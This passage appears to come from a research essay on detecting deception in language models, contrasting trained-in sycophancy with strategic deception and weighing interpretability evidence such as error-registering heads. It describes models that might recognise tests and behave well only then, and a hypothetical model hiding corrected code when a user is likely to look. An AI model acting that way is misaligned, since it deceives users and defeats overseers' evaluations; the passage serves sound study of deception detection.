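Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy from what they want a deception detector to find. They accept that it can do serious harm, for example by reinforcing delusions in vulnerable users. But researchers can measure sycophancy from a model's behaviour and adjust training to reduce it. A model that deceives strategically and recognises when it is being tested could behave well during the test, so researchers would need another way to detect its deception.

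Shi and colleagues also expect the risks to grow differently, because behavioural deception should stay within the range of what training rewarded, whereas strategic deception is limited only by what the model can do. Better training signals should reduce behavioural deception, but reducing strategic deception may require limits on a model's goals and on its knowledge of its own situation.

A system can adapt to being tested without planning to. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tested simulated organisms and removed those that reproduced fastest. The organisms evolved to "play dead" during the test and reproduce quickly the rest of the time. This happened because selection favoured organisms that behaved differently during the test, not because the organisms had any theory of what the researchers believed.

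A conditioned response works only if a new test resembles those used in training, whereas a planner could work out how to behave in an unfamiliar one. Unfamiliar tests should therefore detect conditioned responses more often than planned ones, although a test that shares an overlooked cue with the training data could miss both.

Intent matters most for deciding how far to trust a measured improvement. Suppose a developer changes a model's training and its rate of sycophancy falls from 30% to 2% on a varied set of new prompts. If the sycophancy was a conditioned response, the drop is good evidence that users will see less of it. But if the model had agreed with users as part of a plan and could recognise the prompts as a test, it might have become less sycophantic only when tested.

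Cooney draws a similar distinction between two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* treats a detector as one auditing tool among many, which only has to help catch harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. The *strong hope* is that a detector could support confident claims about belief, such as that there is at least a 95% chance a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A single harmful act may be a mistake that never recurs, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more such acts. For ordinary sycophancy, a detector that fulfils only the weak hope is usually enough.

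### What a represented truth shows about planning

Shi and colleagues' definition of strategic deception requires evidence that a system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and chooses its output for that reason. A signal that the user is wrong meets none of these requirements. Shi and colleagues note that models engaged in behavioural deception may also encode the correct answer while giving a false one. They expect a strategic deceiver to also represent what the other person believes and why misleading them would be useful.

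An error signal can still make it more likely that a model planned to mislead, by ruling out other explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a model gives a sycophantic answer, there is a 10% chance that it registers the error and plans to mislead, a 30% chance that it registers the error but has no such plan, and a 60% chance that it doesn't register the error. If researchers then establish that the model did register the error, the chance of a plan rises to 25%, but the model is still three times as likely to have no plan. Researchers would need evidence about the plan itself to change that ratio.

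The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found carry a reference to the answer the user named, but representing that answer is different from predicting what the user will believe after reading the reply. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a direction in a model's vectors, from its *content*, which is what it represents. Researchers have located a vehicle in these heads, but its content could be as simple as "the option mentioned in the user's sentence".

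Pandey also compared the heads that respond to users' errors with those that matter when a prompt tells the model to lie. In seven models, between 25% and 74% of the top heads were the same. This overlap does not show that a sycophantic model has a plan, because a model can follow a prompt to lie without trying to change what anyone believes.

Finding no representation of a plan would not settle the question either. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal feature for this tactic, because each such move results from a general search for good moves. A language model could likewise deceive systematically without any single feature that represents deception, although Smith and colleagues do not think that current language models work quite like a search program.

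It is also hard to infer a goal from a belief and an action. If someone expects rain and takes an umbrella, we can infer that they want to stay dry, because we know a good deal about what people want. If a model registers that "Hydrogen" is wrong and gives that answer anyway, it might be trying to please the user, following what it takes to be an instruction, or continuing the conversation in a familiar way. It might also have no goal specific to the case. Researchers do not know enough about what language models want, if they want anything, to choose between these explanations from the belief and the answer alone.

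Actions that contradict a model's words can provide better evidence. In a plain conversation, a model can only make statements, and two conflicting statements do not show which one reflects its belief. A model that writes software or uses other tools can tell a user one thing and act on another. If it told a user that their incorrect formula was right but used the correct formula in its own code, it would clearly have information that contradicted its reply. To show that it was also trying to mislead the user, researchers would have to find that it hid the corrected code when the user was likely to look and left it visible otherwise.
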